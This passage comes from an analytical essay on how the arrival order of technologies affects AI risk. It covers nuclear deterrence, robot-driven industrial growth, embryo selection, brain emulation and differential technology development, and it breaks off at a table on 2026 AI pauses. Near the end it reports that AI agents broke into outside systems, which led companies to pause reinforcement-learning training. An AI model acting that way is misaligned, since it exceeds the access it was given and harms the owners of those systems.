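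Much of this is worth doing whatever happens with AI. Quieter submarines and backup communications make a first strike less attractive without threatening anybody. Other counters, most obviously missile defence, are harder to tell apart from preparations for an attack. Rideout also assumes that a country can survive being second. If a new weapon could disarm it within hours, resilience would not be enough, and only an agreement made beforehand would help. Pimpale doubts that the leading country would sign one, because it would give up more than its rival. Fear of accidental war might still persuade it to sign.

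### How the danger changes with the pace of AI

In the sudden world, nobody has time to fill the oceans with sensors or orbit with interceptors, so the danger comes from software. Within a few weeks, a state could become much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, and its rivals would see no change. Winter-Levy accepts that this could create a dangerous period, though he expects caution and bureaucracy to slow any government's response. Existing arsenals would still matter a great deal, because a country losing the race could threaten to use them. It is much less certain whether they would restrain a superintelligence or the people who controlled it.

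Pimpale's scenario is most plausible under broad acceleration, which gives a leading country the years it needs to build new weapons. But rivals could watch the satellites go up and respond, so an expensive arms race with more warheads on higher alert is more likely. Drones and other conventional weapons would change who wins smaller wars, giving the advantage to countries that can manufacture in huge quantities.

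If reasoning tools come first, they could help governments judge whether a rival is close to a disarming strike, and so avoid a war over a false alarm. They could also contribute to such a war if a leader trusted a confident estimate that nobody had been able to test.

A long delay before superintelligence allows many rounds of measure and countermeasure, and arsenals that are safe today could become vulnerable in some of them. It also leaves time for treaties on interceptors and anti-satellite weapons. If the delay itself depends on a treaty, each government's ability to retaliate helps make that treaty safe to sign, because a rival that cheated on AI would still face the threat of nuclear retaliation.

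## Robots and advanced manufacturing

A country that wants thousands of interceptors in orbit has to manufacture them, just as it has to manufacture chips and build power stations and vaccine plants. AI can produce designs at almost no cost, but building them takes machines, materials and workers. Physical production may therefore limit nearly everything else that AI makes possible. Production time is a large part of the deployment delay *D* in the timing formula.

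Workers are the hardest input to expand, because a factory can make more machines but not more people. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have nobody to run them. Robots that could build robots and factories would remove this limit.

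### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how this could happen in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers in existing factories, for instance by talking them through unfamiliar jobs. Physical output rises tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the human workers. The robots and the factories that make them can then copy themselves about once a year.
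3. Tiny machines build objects to molecular precision and copy themselves much faster.

The one-year figure applies if AI can do all intellectual work but machinery is no better than today's. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to increase later, because manufacturers usually become more efficient as they gain experience. The tenfold rise in the first stage looks optimistic, since making ten times as many cars would also take nearly ten times as much steel.

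Suppose that machinery worth $100 makes $110 of new machinery a year, while $10 of the old machinery wears out. If the owners reinvest all the output, their stock of machinery doubles to $200 in one year. If they consume half of it, the stock grows 45% a year and takes about 22 months to double.

Binder does a much fuller calculation with official American data from 2017 on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A fully automated economy using the same production methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If only half the output were reinvested, it would double in 20 months.

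How much capacity grows depends heavily on its doubling time. Over five years, capacity grows 32-fold (2⁵) if it doubles every year, but about threefold (2^(5/3) ≈ 3.2) if it doubles every three years.

Even on Binder's assumptions, the first five years would look more like the slower case. Today's economy has few of the machine tools it would need to make robots in bulk, so total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two, so after five years it would be about 2.8 times today's level.

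Some jobs may also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because those freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. That argument works for simple jobs, but a laid-off driver can't quickly become a specialist in chip-making equipment.

### What robots can do now

Ordinary industrial robots, mostly fixed arms that repeat one task, are already common. International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives the largest markets in 2025:

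| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots, and Chinese companies made 55% of those. China has room to install many more, since it has only 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea, according to The Robot Report. But the International Federation of Robotics expects worldwide installations to grow by only about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

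An explosion would need machines that can switch between many jobs. Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt, and their numbers are growing fast from a tiny base. Shipment counts for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to more than 30,000 in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), while 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports an industry body's figure of over 40,000. The counts may differ partly because sources disagree on whether a robot on wheels is humanoid. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in that period, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

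Most of these humanoid robots don't do ordinary work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that 33.6% went to entertainment and 27% to research and data collection, compared with 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics.

Humanoid robots in factories are slower than human workers. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker, and the company is aiming for 80% by 2027 (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). BMW told reporters that the humanoid it is testing in South Carolina is slower than its staff (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). Ben Armstrong of MIT, quoted in the same article, thinks simpler machines could do many of these jobs far more cheaply.

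Reliability is improving quickly, at least on easy tasks. Xiaomi's robot succeeded in 90.2% of its attempts to supply nuts to a car production line in March 2026 and 98% in July, while people succeed about 99% of the time. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) calculates that the robot would fail almost eight times in an eight-hour shift, compared with four times for a person. These are Xiaomi's own figures, and they don't include how often technicians had to step in.

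Longer jobs require robots to be much more reliable at each step. If a job has 50 steps and a robot can't correct its mistakes, it will finish only 36% of the time with 98% reliability per step, and 95% of the time with 99.9%.

Forecasts differ widely. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* quotes the co-founder of a robotics laboratory who expects a robot to assemble others like itself in less than two years. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) argues that the remaining problems will take many years, perhaps decades, to solve. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) cites a measure on which language models' ability to control robots doubles every two months. That supports the optimistic forecasts on software, but is little evidence of how long a robot's joints will last.

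### When a robot pays for itself

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Based on current figures, payback would take much longer.

At 40% of human productivity, the robot saves $12 an hour and takes 2,500 hours to recover its $30,000 price. *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead* (Jacobs) quotes a McKinsey partner who says the machine accounts for only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deploying robots. That would raise the total cost to $150,000 and the payback time to 12,500 hours. *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that Figure's robots worked 1,250 hours altogether in an 11-month trial at BMW. At that rate, 12,500 hours would take about nine years.

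Nine years is too pessimistic an estimate for the future. A trial isn't meant to run around the clock, and lighter robots may need less of the safety equipment that accounts for most of the other $80. Prices are falling too. Hindustan Times reports that the average humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree cost 72% less in 2025 than in 2023.

### Parts, power and permits

Useful robots would still take time to produce in quantity. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If demand became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Their estimate leaves out robots that help to build robots, which would speed up production after the first few waves.

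The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If humanoid makers bought the world's entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 robots a year. More complex hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But reducers are far easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese companies are already adding capacity.

A new factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can cut the Western time to 6 to 10 months. China also makes about nine-tenths of the strongest rare-earth magnets, which many robot motors use. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoid and four-legged robots and related parts, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). The ban may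 protect American manufacturers, but it also raises the price of robots and parts they could use to expand.

Binder doubts that mineral shortages would stop explosive growth, because mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would hardly slow growth. This argument holds over decades, but a new mine often takes more than ten years to open, and a motor missing one cheap magnet doesn't work. Oil would run short, and an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. Regulation could cause longer delays, though Binder expects at least one country to permit the robots for the sake of the profits.

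Cheaper energy from solar panels or fusion would help industry more than AI. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $840 at 6 cents each, or about a third of a typical aluminium price of $2,500 a tonne. An AI chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts uses about $740 of electricity a year at the same rate, while the chip and its share of the server might cost $8,000 a year. Free electricity would make computing only about 8% cheaper, although plentiful power would let companies open data centres sooner. Solar panels are already cheap and quick to install, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet.

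### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone. A head start is not enough by itself. Suppose a country with 25% of the world economy begins doubling its output every year, two years before everyone else does. Its output grows from 25 to 100 while the others' combined output stays at 75, which gives it 57% of the world economy. Once the others also double every year, its share stops rising.

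The argument needs growth that keeps accelerating, so that a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* *Y*₀ *t*)

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. If one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, the larger has 86% of the total by the time it has grown tenfold, and 98% by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

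To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. If a country with 25% tried this alone, the others could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States and its allies already have more than half. But no country makes everything it needs, and Forethought imagines that suddenly cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that expected its output to double every year might accept that loss.

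Imitation is a more serious obstacle, because countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, for example to German factories, which would put the new robots in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose money and might lose the customers to companies from rival countries. Forethought thinks one country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks would drop sharply once AIs, rather than people, held the secrets. This is more convincing for software than for robots, which buyers can take apart and copy.

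Unclaimed resources could make a lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would be almost impossible to catch up with. But a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of that energy unless arriving first gave it an extra advantage. Forethought sets aside military responses. This is a large omission because a nuclear-armed rival could threaten war long before it became economically irrelevant.

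### Building with molecules

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a far more powerful kind of factory in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny machines would press reactive molecules together at exact positions to form chosen chemical bonds, and larger machines would assemble the results into everyday objects. Drexler calculated that a desktop device could make roughly its own weight in products in about an hour. If the device could also copy itself, its owner could expand production with little need for conventional factories.

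The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the molecular tools would be too bulky and would stick to what they were moving. Drexler replied that living cells already build proteins with molecular machines. This shows that some precise assembly is possible, but only for certain materials and in water.

In a 2006 review, *A Matter of Size*, the US National Academies concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the kind of system Drexler proposed, or the best route to building one. They did not declare his idea impossible, and they recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments.

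Progress since then has been piecemeal. Researchers can fold DNA into chosen shapes and design new proteins, and in 2013 a team at Manchester built a molecular machine that joined a few amino acids in order. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory, or a machine that could make most of its own parts.

People often expect this technology only after superintelligence, because it would need a long series of difficult inventions, each tested in a laboratory. If 30 years of research remain and AI makes 60% of it ten times faster, the research still takes 13.8 years. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments. Molecular manufacturing therefore probably matters more for what a superintelligence could do with it than for who builds one, except after a very long delay. (Designed proteins and DNA structures may be useful much sooner.)

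### How much robots matter in each world

In the sudden world, a robot boom comes too late, because even a fast new factory takes half a year to build. Existing factories would still matter, since a new superintelligence would need them to affect the physical world. If an American company built the superintelligence while China had most of the robots, each side would have something the other needed. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Such governments can often overrule local objections to factories and power lines.

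Robots matter most in the broad-acceleration world, where growth has years to compound. They would probably favour the country that already manufactures the most, currently China. They would also make weapons cheaper and governments less dependent on their citizens' work. Reasoning tools could help governments anticipate these changes but would not speed up factory construction. If robots became useful enough without much better AI, capacity could still grow during a long delay. Doubling every three years, for example, would increase it 16-fold in 12 years.

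A few measurements would show whether to expect an explosion sooner. One is the payback period. A robot that cost $60,000 installed, worked 16 hours a day and reached UBTech's target of 80% of a human worker's output would pay for itself in about five months at a wage of $30 an hour, which would attract huge investment. Another is whether robots complete 99.9% of operations successfully over several months, as measured by the customer rather than the manufacturer.

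Durability matters just as much, because if a robot takes a year to build its replacement and lasts only a year, the number of robots never grows. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026) reports that the American company Reflex Robotics wants its joints to survive 20 million bends. A joint that bent every two seconds around the clock would reach that number in about 15 months. The clearest warning sign of an industrial explosion would therefore be a factory where robots did most of the work of making robots, and each one lasted long enough to help build several more.

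## Enhanced humans and emulated brains

Some researchers rank human enhancement among the most valuable technologies that could come before superintelligence, because making AI safe may be too hard for the people now working on it. Bostrom made a tentative version of this argument. Enhancement is slow, however, because a more capable person takes two decades to grow up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt advanced AI, has suggested using the extra time to make people smarter. Another hope is to copy a human mind into a computer, because people might find it easier to trust a mind that started with human values than one designed by engineers.

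### The arithmetic of embryo selection

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo to the womb. A few cells from each embryo are enough to calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. If parents choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence, the expected gain in IQ over a random choice is about

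*i*(*n*) × 7.5 × *r*

Here *i*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* embryos should be above their average, in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between the scores and the embryos' real genetic differences. The 7.5 comes from assuming that genes explain half of the variation in IQ, and that half of this genetic variation occurs between siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so these assumptions give 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5.

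Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* that choosing the best of ten embryos, for which *i* is 1.54, would add about 11.5 IQ points if prediction were perfect. With *r* at 0.3, the gain is about 3.5 points. Extra embryos help less and less, since *i* rises only from 1.16 for five embryos to 1.87 for 20 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Most studies report the share of IQ differences that a score predicts rather than *r*. If *v* is that share among siblings, *r* is roughly √(2*v*). The values of *r* in the table come from this formula or from working backwards from the published gain.

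| Estimate | *r* | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 2019 | 0.26 | 3 points |
| Later public score (*v* = 4.9%) | 0.31 | 3.6 points |
| Ceiling from sibling data (*v* = 14%) | 0.53 | 6 points |
| Claim by the company Nucleus Genomics in 2026 (*v* = 19%) | 0.62 | 7 points |
| Ceiling if common variants explain a third of IQ differences | 0.8 | 9 points |
| Perfect prediction | 1 | 11.5 points |

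The 6-point ceiling comes from *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay which notes that a person's IQ score typically changes by 8 points when they retake the test a month later. The 9-point ceiling comes from Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which assumes that common variants predict much more.

Nucleus's claim is above the lower ceiling, partly because the company corrects for an unreliable test. The UK Biobank, a large research database, measured reasoning with a test lasting a few minutes, and people's scores correlate at only about 0.6 when they retake it. Without a correction of that size, Nucleus's 19% would be about 11%. The correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability rather than luck on one test. The same correction would raise the critic's ceiling from 6 points to about 8. Nucleus's claim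 is therefore possible, but it would mean the company had already achieved most of the gain that sibling data suggest is available.

### What companies sell and what critics dispute

Nucleus advertises a larger number, 14.3 IQ points. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) explains that this is the predicted gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The gain from choosing the best embryo instead of a random one is about half that. With five embryos, which Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) describes as typical for one IVF cycle, the claimed gain is about 5 points. Even that assumes the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which often doesn't happen.

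In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company, had overstated the accuracy of its predictions, including those for IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal, according to *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (The Biotech Times, 2026). A rival, Herasight, also screens for IQ, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026).

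Much of the scientific dispute is about what the scores measure. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (Lin, 2026) notes that scores explain up to 18% of differences in cognitive and educational outcomes. But most studies compare unrelated people, so some of this predictive power may come from family circumstances, which are the same for all of a couple's embryos. *Science fictions* adds that variants associated with higher ability in a child sometimes seem to have the opposite association when the parents carry them. Nobody has a good explanation for this, which is a reason to distrust precise forecasts. Nucleus tested its score on siblings of European ancestry, and such scores usually work less well for other groups.

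The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening of embryos was not ready for clinical use, even for disease (ASRM, 2025). ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) rules out using the screening to select non-medical traits. These opinions don't bind American companies. Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic selection, though loopholes exist, according to Live Science (2026).

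ASRM also raises the medical risks of IVF, possible effects on genetic diversity and unequal access. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* mentions a customer who paid about $10,000, while City News Service's *Super babies?* gives a price of $50,000 to $200,000 for a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection. Supporters reply that parents already choose between embryos, and that more information lets them choose better. This reply is strongest for serious diseases and much weaker if the information is wrong. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticises Nucleus for making genetic counselling optional.

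Raising average IQ by a few points matters most at the top of the distribution. About 100,000 American babies a year are born through IVF. If their average IQ were 100, about 135 of them would score above 145. Raising the average to 105 would increase that to about 380. But roughly 4,900 of all American babies born each year should score that high anyway, so using embryo selection in every IVF birth would add only about 5%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expected significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

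### Editing, repeated selection and adult enhancement

Editing could in principle do more, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents have. But each known variant has a tiny effect on intelligence, and researchers often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants causes it. A large gain would take dozens or hundreds of edits. If each of 50 edits had a 99% chance of causing no harm, the chance that none of them caused harm would be only 61%. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, went to prison, and American law stops regulators from considering trials of edited embryos. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) considers it unclear how embryo editing would affect the species.

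Selecting over several generations of cells could bring much larger changes. Scientists would take stem cells from the best-scoring embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Only the last embryos would become children. Five rounds at 3.5 points each would add about 17 points, or somewhat less as selection reduced the genetic variation. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the theoretical gain at several standard deviations and identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main obstacle. Researchers have produced healthy mice, but not people, from eggs made this way. The company Conception is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. Even if it succeeds, scores that are accurate for ordinary people might be inaccurate for combinations of genes that nobody has had.

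All these methods have the same delay. A child born in 2028 would start doing research around 2050 and probably do their best work later. In the timing formula, *D* is about 22 years, and AI cannot shorten it. Better genetic scores next year would therefore hardly change when that research starts.

Enhancing adults would avoid this wait. Bostrom calculated that a drug that made ten million scientists 1% more effective would help science about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. No known drug reliably does this for healthy, rested people. Stimulants such as modafinil can help people who are tired, but their other benefits are small and inconsistent. Editing genes in an adult brain would require delivering the editing tools safely to billions of cells, and many of the relevant genes may have most of their effect before birth or in childhood. Better sleep and treatment for depression may be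 the most useful enhancements available to today's safety researchers.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces read electrical activity in the brain and translate it into commands for a machine. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, had given its implant to at least 21 people by early 2026, most of them paralysed. The implant has about 1,000 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Synchron threads its device through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull but yields a coarser signal. Paradromics received permission in late 2025 to begin a trial aimed at restoring speech.

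The results can greatly improve a patient's life. In 2023 a Stanford team enabled a woman who could no longer speak clearly to produce 62 words a minute by attempting to talk, although the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. A team at the University of California, Davis, later achieved about 97% accuracy at around 32 words a minute. People ordinarily talk at about 160 words a minute. Neuralink reported that its first patient could control a cursor at about 8 bits per second, compared with about 10 for a healthy person using a mouse.

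So a healthy person who had brain surgery to get such an implant would probably communicate more slowly than before. Faster implants would remove that disadvantage, but researchers rarely fail to solve a problem because they type too slowly. Enhancement would require a device that improved memory or reasoning, and scientists know far less about writing useful information into the brain than about reading commands from it. A direct link to an AI wouldn't solve this, because the user would still have to understand what the AI sent. A fair test would compare healthy researchers who had the implant with equally good researchers who used a keyboard and the same AI.

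### How to emulate a brain

Emulating a brain would take four steps:

1. Scanning: preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with powerful microscopes.
2. Mapping: trace every neuron through the images and record its connections, called synapses.
3. Modelling: work out how each cell and synapse behaves, including how it changes with learning.
4. Running: simulate the whole system fast enough, with a real or virtual body.

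Mapping has advanced the most. In October 2024 the international FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. AI did most of the tracing, but correcting its mistakes still took about 33 person-years. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so correcting a map of a whole one at the same rate per neuron would take about 17,000 person-years.

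In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of its brain. The map contains more than 500 million synapses, and the researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos. These recordings are valuable because a wiring map does not show what the cells do. Scientists published a nearly complete map of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the worm.

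Some brain simulations sound more complete than they are. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and presented it as an embodied brain emulation. The brain was a simplified model based on the FlyWire map. Every neuron follows the same basic rule, and the model does not learn. FlyWire had not mapped the fly's nerve cord, which helps to control its legs, so signals from a few brain neurons switched on ready-made movement programs in an existing virtual body. The video usefully showed that a wiring map can produce sensible signals, but most of the skill in walking came from outside the simulated brain. A large simulation of a mouse's cortex, announced in November 2025, had almost ten million neurons, but its wiring was based on statistical patterns rather than one animal's brain.

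Estimates from 2023 put the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain in the billions of dollars. E11 Bio, a non-profit, hopes to reduce this to around $100 million by labelling neurons with molecular barcodes that make tracing errors easier to catch. Maximilian Schons, who led a 2025 review of the field, has suggested that a convincing mouse emulation could be built in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. These dates are guesses, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second if a simple model of each neuron is enough, which is roughly what today's largest supercomputers can do. If the model must include the detailed electrical behaviour of each part of a cell, it would take about 10²², or 10,000 times as many.

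### Should anyone promote emulation?

*Superintelligence 27* gives three reasons why emulations might be safer than designed AI, along with Bostrom's doubts about each. People understand how humans perform, so they might be able to predict what an emulation could do, but they would know much less about a modified one. An emulation might inherit human values, but a copy good enough to do useful work might be too crude to preserve them, and humans with great power have often behaved badly. Emulations might also bring a slower transition, giving people more time to respond. Bostrom doubts this, and a slow transition would make it more likely that many competing groups ended up with the technology.

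A world with emulations would probably still build superintelligent AI later, which would add a second dangerous transition. That transition might be safer than it would be today, because fast-thinking emulations would be closer in ability to the AI they had to control. A thousand copies of one good safety researcher, each running ten times as fast as a person, could also do 10,000 years of work on the problem in a year.

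Attempting emulation could also backfire by producing brain-like AI first, the technology coupling that worried Bostrom. Suppose, using invented numbers, that designed AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and brain-like AI 35%. If emulation comes first, the emulation transition carries a 5% risk and the later AI transition 10%, so the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%, which is lower than the risk from designed AI. But if an emulation project has only an even chance of avoiding brain-like AI, the average risk is about 25%, which is worse than not attempting emulation. The project would need about a 73% chance of avoiding brain-like AI to break even.

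Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who were pessimistic about solving the control problem and expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. That timing now looks much less likely, because AI has advanced far faster than brain emulation. His fear of brain-like AI is also less pressing, since developers can make rapid progress without copying a brain. The main remaining reason to fund emulation is to prepare for a long delay. Anyone running such a project would also have to decide what they owe to an emulated person who might be able to suffer.

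### Only a very long wait leaves room for most of these

In the sudden world, only modest help for adults arrives in time. The genetic routes also come too late in the broad-acceleration world, because a few extra years make little difference to them. Even a long delay may be too short. If a treaty postponed superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, children selected in 2028 would still be at school when it ended. Genetic selection needs a delay of at least 25 years, and its effects would be largest if selection over several generations of cells worked.

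Emulation is less predictable because AI could do much of the work. If 22 years of research remain and AI makes 70% of it ten times faster, the research would take about eight years, which might be short enough for the broad-acceleration world. AI should speed up neuron tracing a lot, but preserving brains and recording from living animals will probably stay slow. If reasoning tools came first, they would give today's researchers some of the help expected from enhancement, decades before enhanced embryos could grow up to provide it.

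A long delay to superintelligence imposed by treaty would make brain emulation more useful and harder to govern. Governments would have to decide whether an emulated researcher counts as a person or as advanced AI. If the treaty didn't cover emulations, a country could run thousands of them on its permitted computers to restart the race to superintelligence.

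## Whether the order of arrival can be changed

Funding brain emulation as a safety measure makes sense only if the money speeds up emulation more than AI. Any advice about which technology should come first similarly assumes that people can change the order. Critics doubt this, and even some sympathetic writers doubt that anyone can tell which order is best.

### From Bostrom's principle to d/acc

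*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the 2002 passage in which Bostrom proposed differential technology development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones). Bostrom thought a ban on a commercially attractive technology would probably fail, but that people could influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers could use it to attack. His 2014 version put more weight on existential risks, including natural ones.

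*Differential Technology Development*, a 2022 paper by Jonas Sandbrink and others, turned the idea into a principle for managing research, which is to find technologies that make other technologies less risky and change the relative timing of the two. The paper describes three kinds of technology to bring forward. Safety technologies alter the dangerous technology itself, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power station. Defensive technologies limit the damage, and substitutes make the dangerous technology unnecessary.

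Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, added a political condition in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called his position "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, with the "d" also standing for decentralised and democratic. He favours defences, such as air filters and secure software, that people can use without handing more power to a central authority. This condition counts against universal surveillance, even if surveillance would stop attacks. In a 2025 update he accepted that defences might come too late if superintelligence was near. He proposed making people who build and use AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted chips designed so that international bodies could cut the world's AI computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

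### Whether money can change the timing

Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Critics of differential development cite the many cases like this. They argue that if several people make an invention as soon as the groundwork exists, its date depends on the groundwork, and extra money changes that date little.

Two attempts to speed up research suggest that money helps most when the groundwork exists and nobody has paid for the remaining steps. In 1971 the US Congress greatly increased spending on cancer research, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, but too much of the basic biology was missing. Covid vaccines arrived in 11 months in 2020, while the previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Scientists already had decades of work on messenger RNA and years of work on related viruses, so governments could save time by paying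 for factories and doses before the trials had finished. Sandberg uses the term "sleeping beauties" for inventions that were feasible but neglected, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances.

Commercial demand makes a small funder's job harder by drawing many teams into the same field. If a breakthrough is equally likely at any moment and one team would need ten years on average, two independent teams would need five years, nine would need about 13 months and ten would need 12. Funding the second team saves five years, but funding the tenth saves only about six weeks, and persuading one of ten teams to stop delays the breakthrough by the same amount. A funder with little money should therefore avoid crowded fields and pay for things that few companies would build, such as treaty verification.

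Demand for a technology can change, however. Nielsen suggests that public opposition delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to explore, even without an outright ban. He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined developers.

Sandberg's survey of past bans suggests that they work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it and when one body can decide on a ban and enforce it. Governments agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Bans on human cloning have also held, because few people wanted it. But American export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s, because code is easy to copy and many people wanted encryption.

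Advanced AI only partly meets these conditions. Training it requires huge data centres and scarce chips, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. Nielsen thinks a rival might need well over a decade to catch up. But demand for AI is enormous, several governments and companies make the decisions, and a finished model is as easy to copy as encryption code.

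### Whether planners can pick the right technologies

Nielsen is more worried that people disagree about what counts as protective. Some well-informed people told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they would help humans keep up with AI. Others thought they were obviously offensive, because a company or government could use them to control people. Other technologies are also hard to classify. A nuclear force that can survive a first strike deters war by threatening to destroy cities. Geoengineering might limit climate change, or it might disrupt the Indian monsoon.

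Trying to change the order of arrival is risky because judgments about the best order can change, as Bostrom's did. In 2002 he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, mainly because it could help defend against nanotechnology. By 2014 he leaned towards having it later because he had changed his view of which danger was greater, not because of a new invention. Anyone who had spent the intervening years accelerating AI on his advice could not have undone that work.

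Nielsen proposes having independent people with different backgrounds reassess each technology regularly. These reviews can reveal when a project's effects have changed, though they won't settle deep disagreements. They also favour modest projects that are useful on several views of the future, such as quieter air filters or better-tested software.

### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

In 2026 the leading companies began to test the other half of the idea, slowing the dangerous technology. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). Later signatures brought the total to 1,171. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they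 did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

Most of the companies' own pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. Several of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This stage of training comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

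| What stopped | How long | What ended it |
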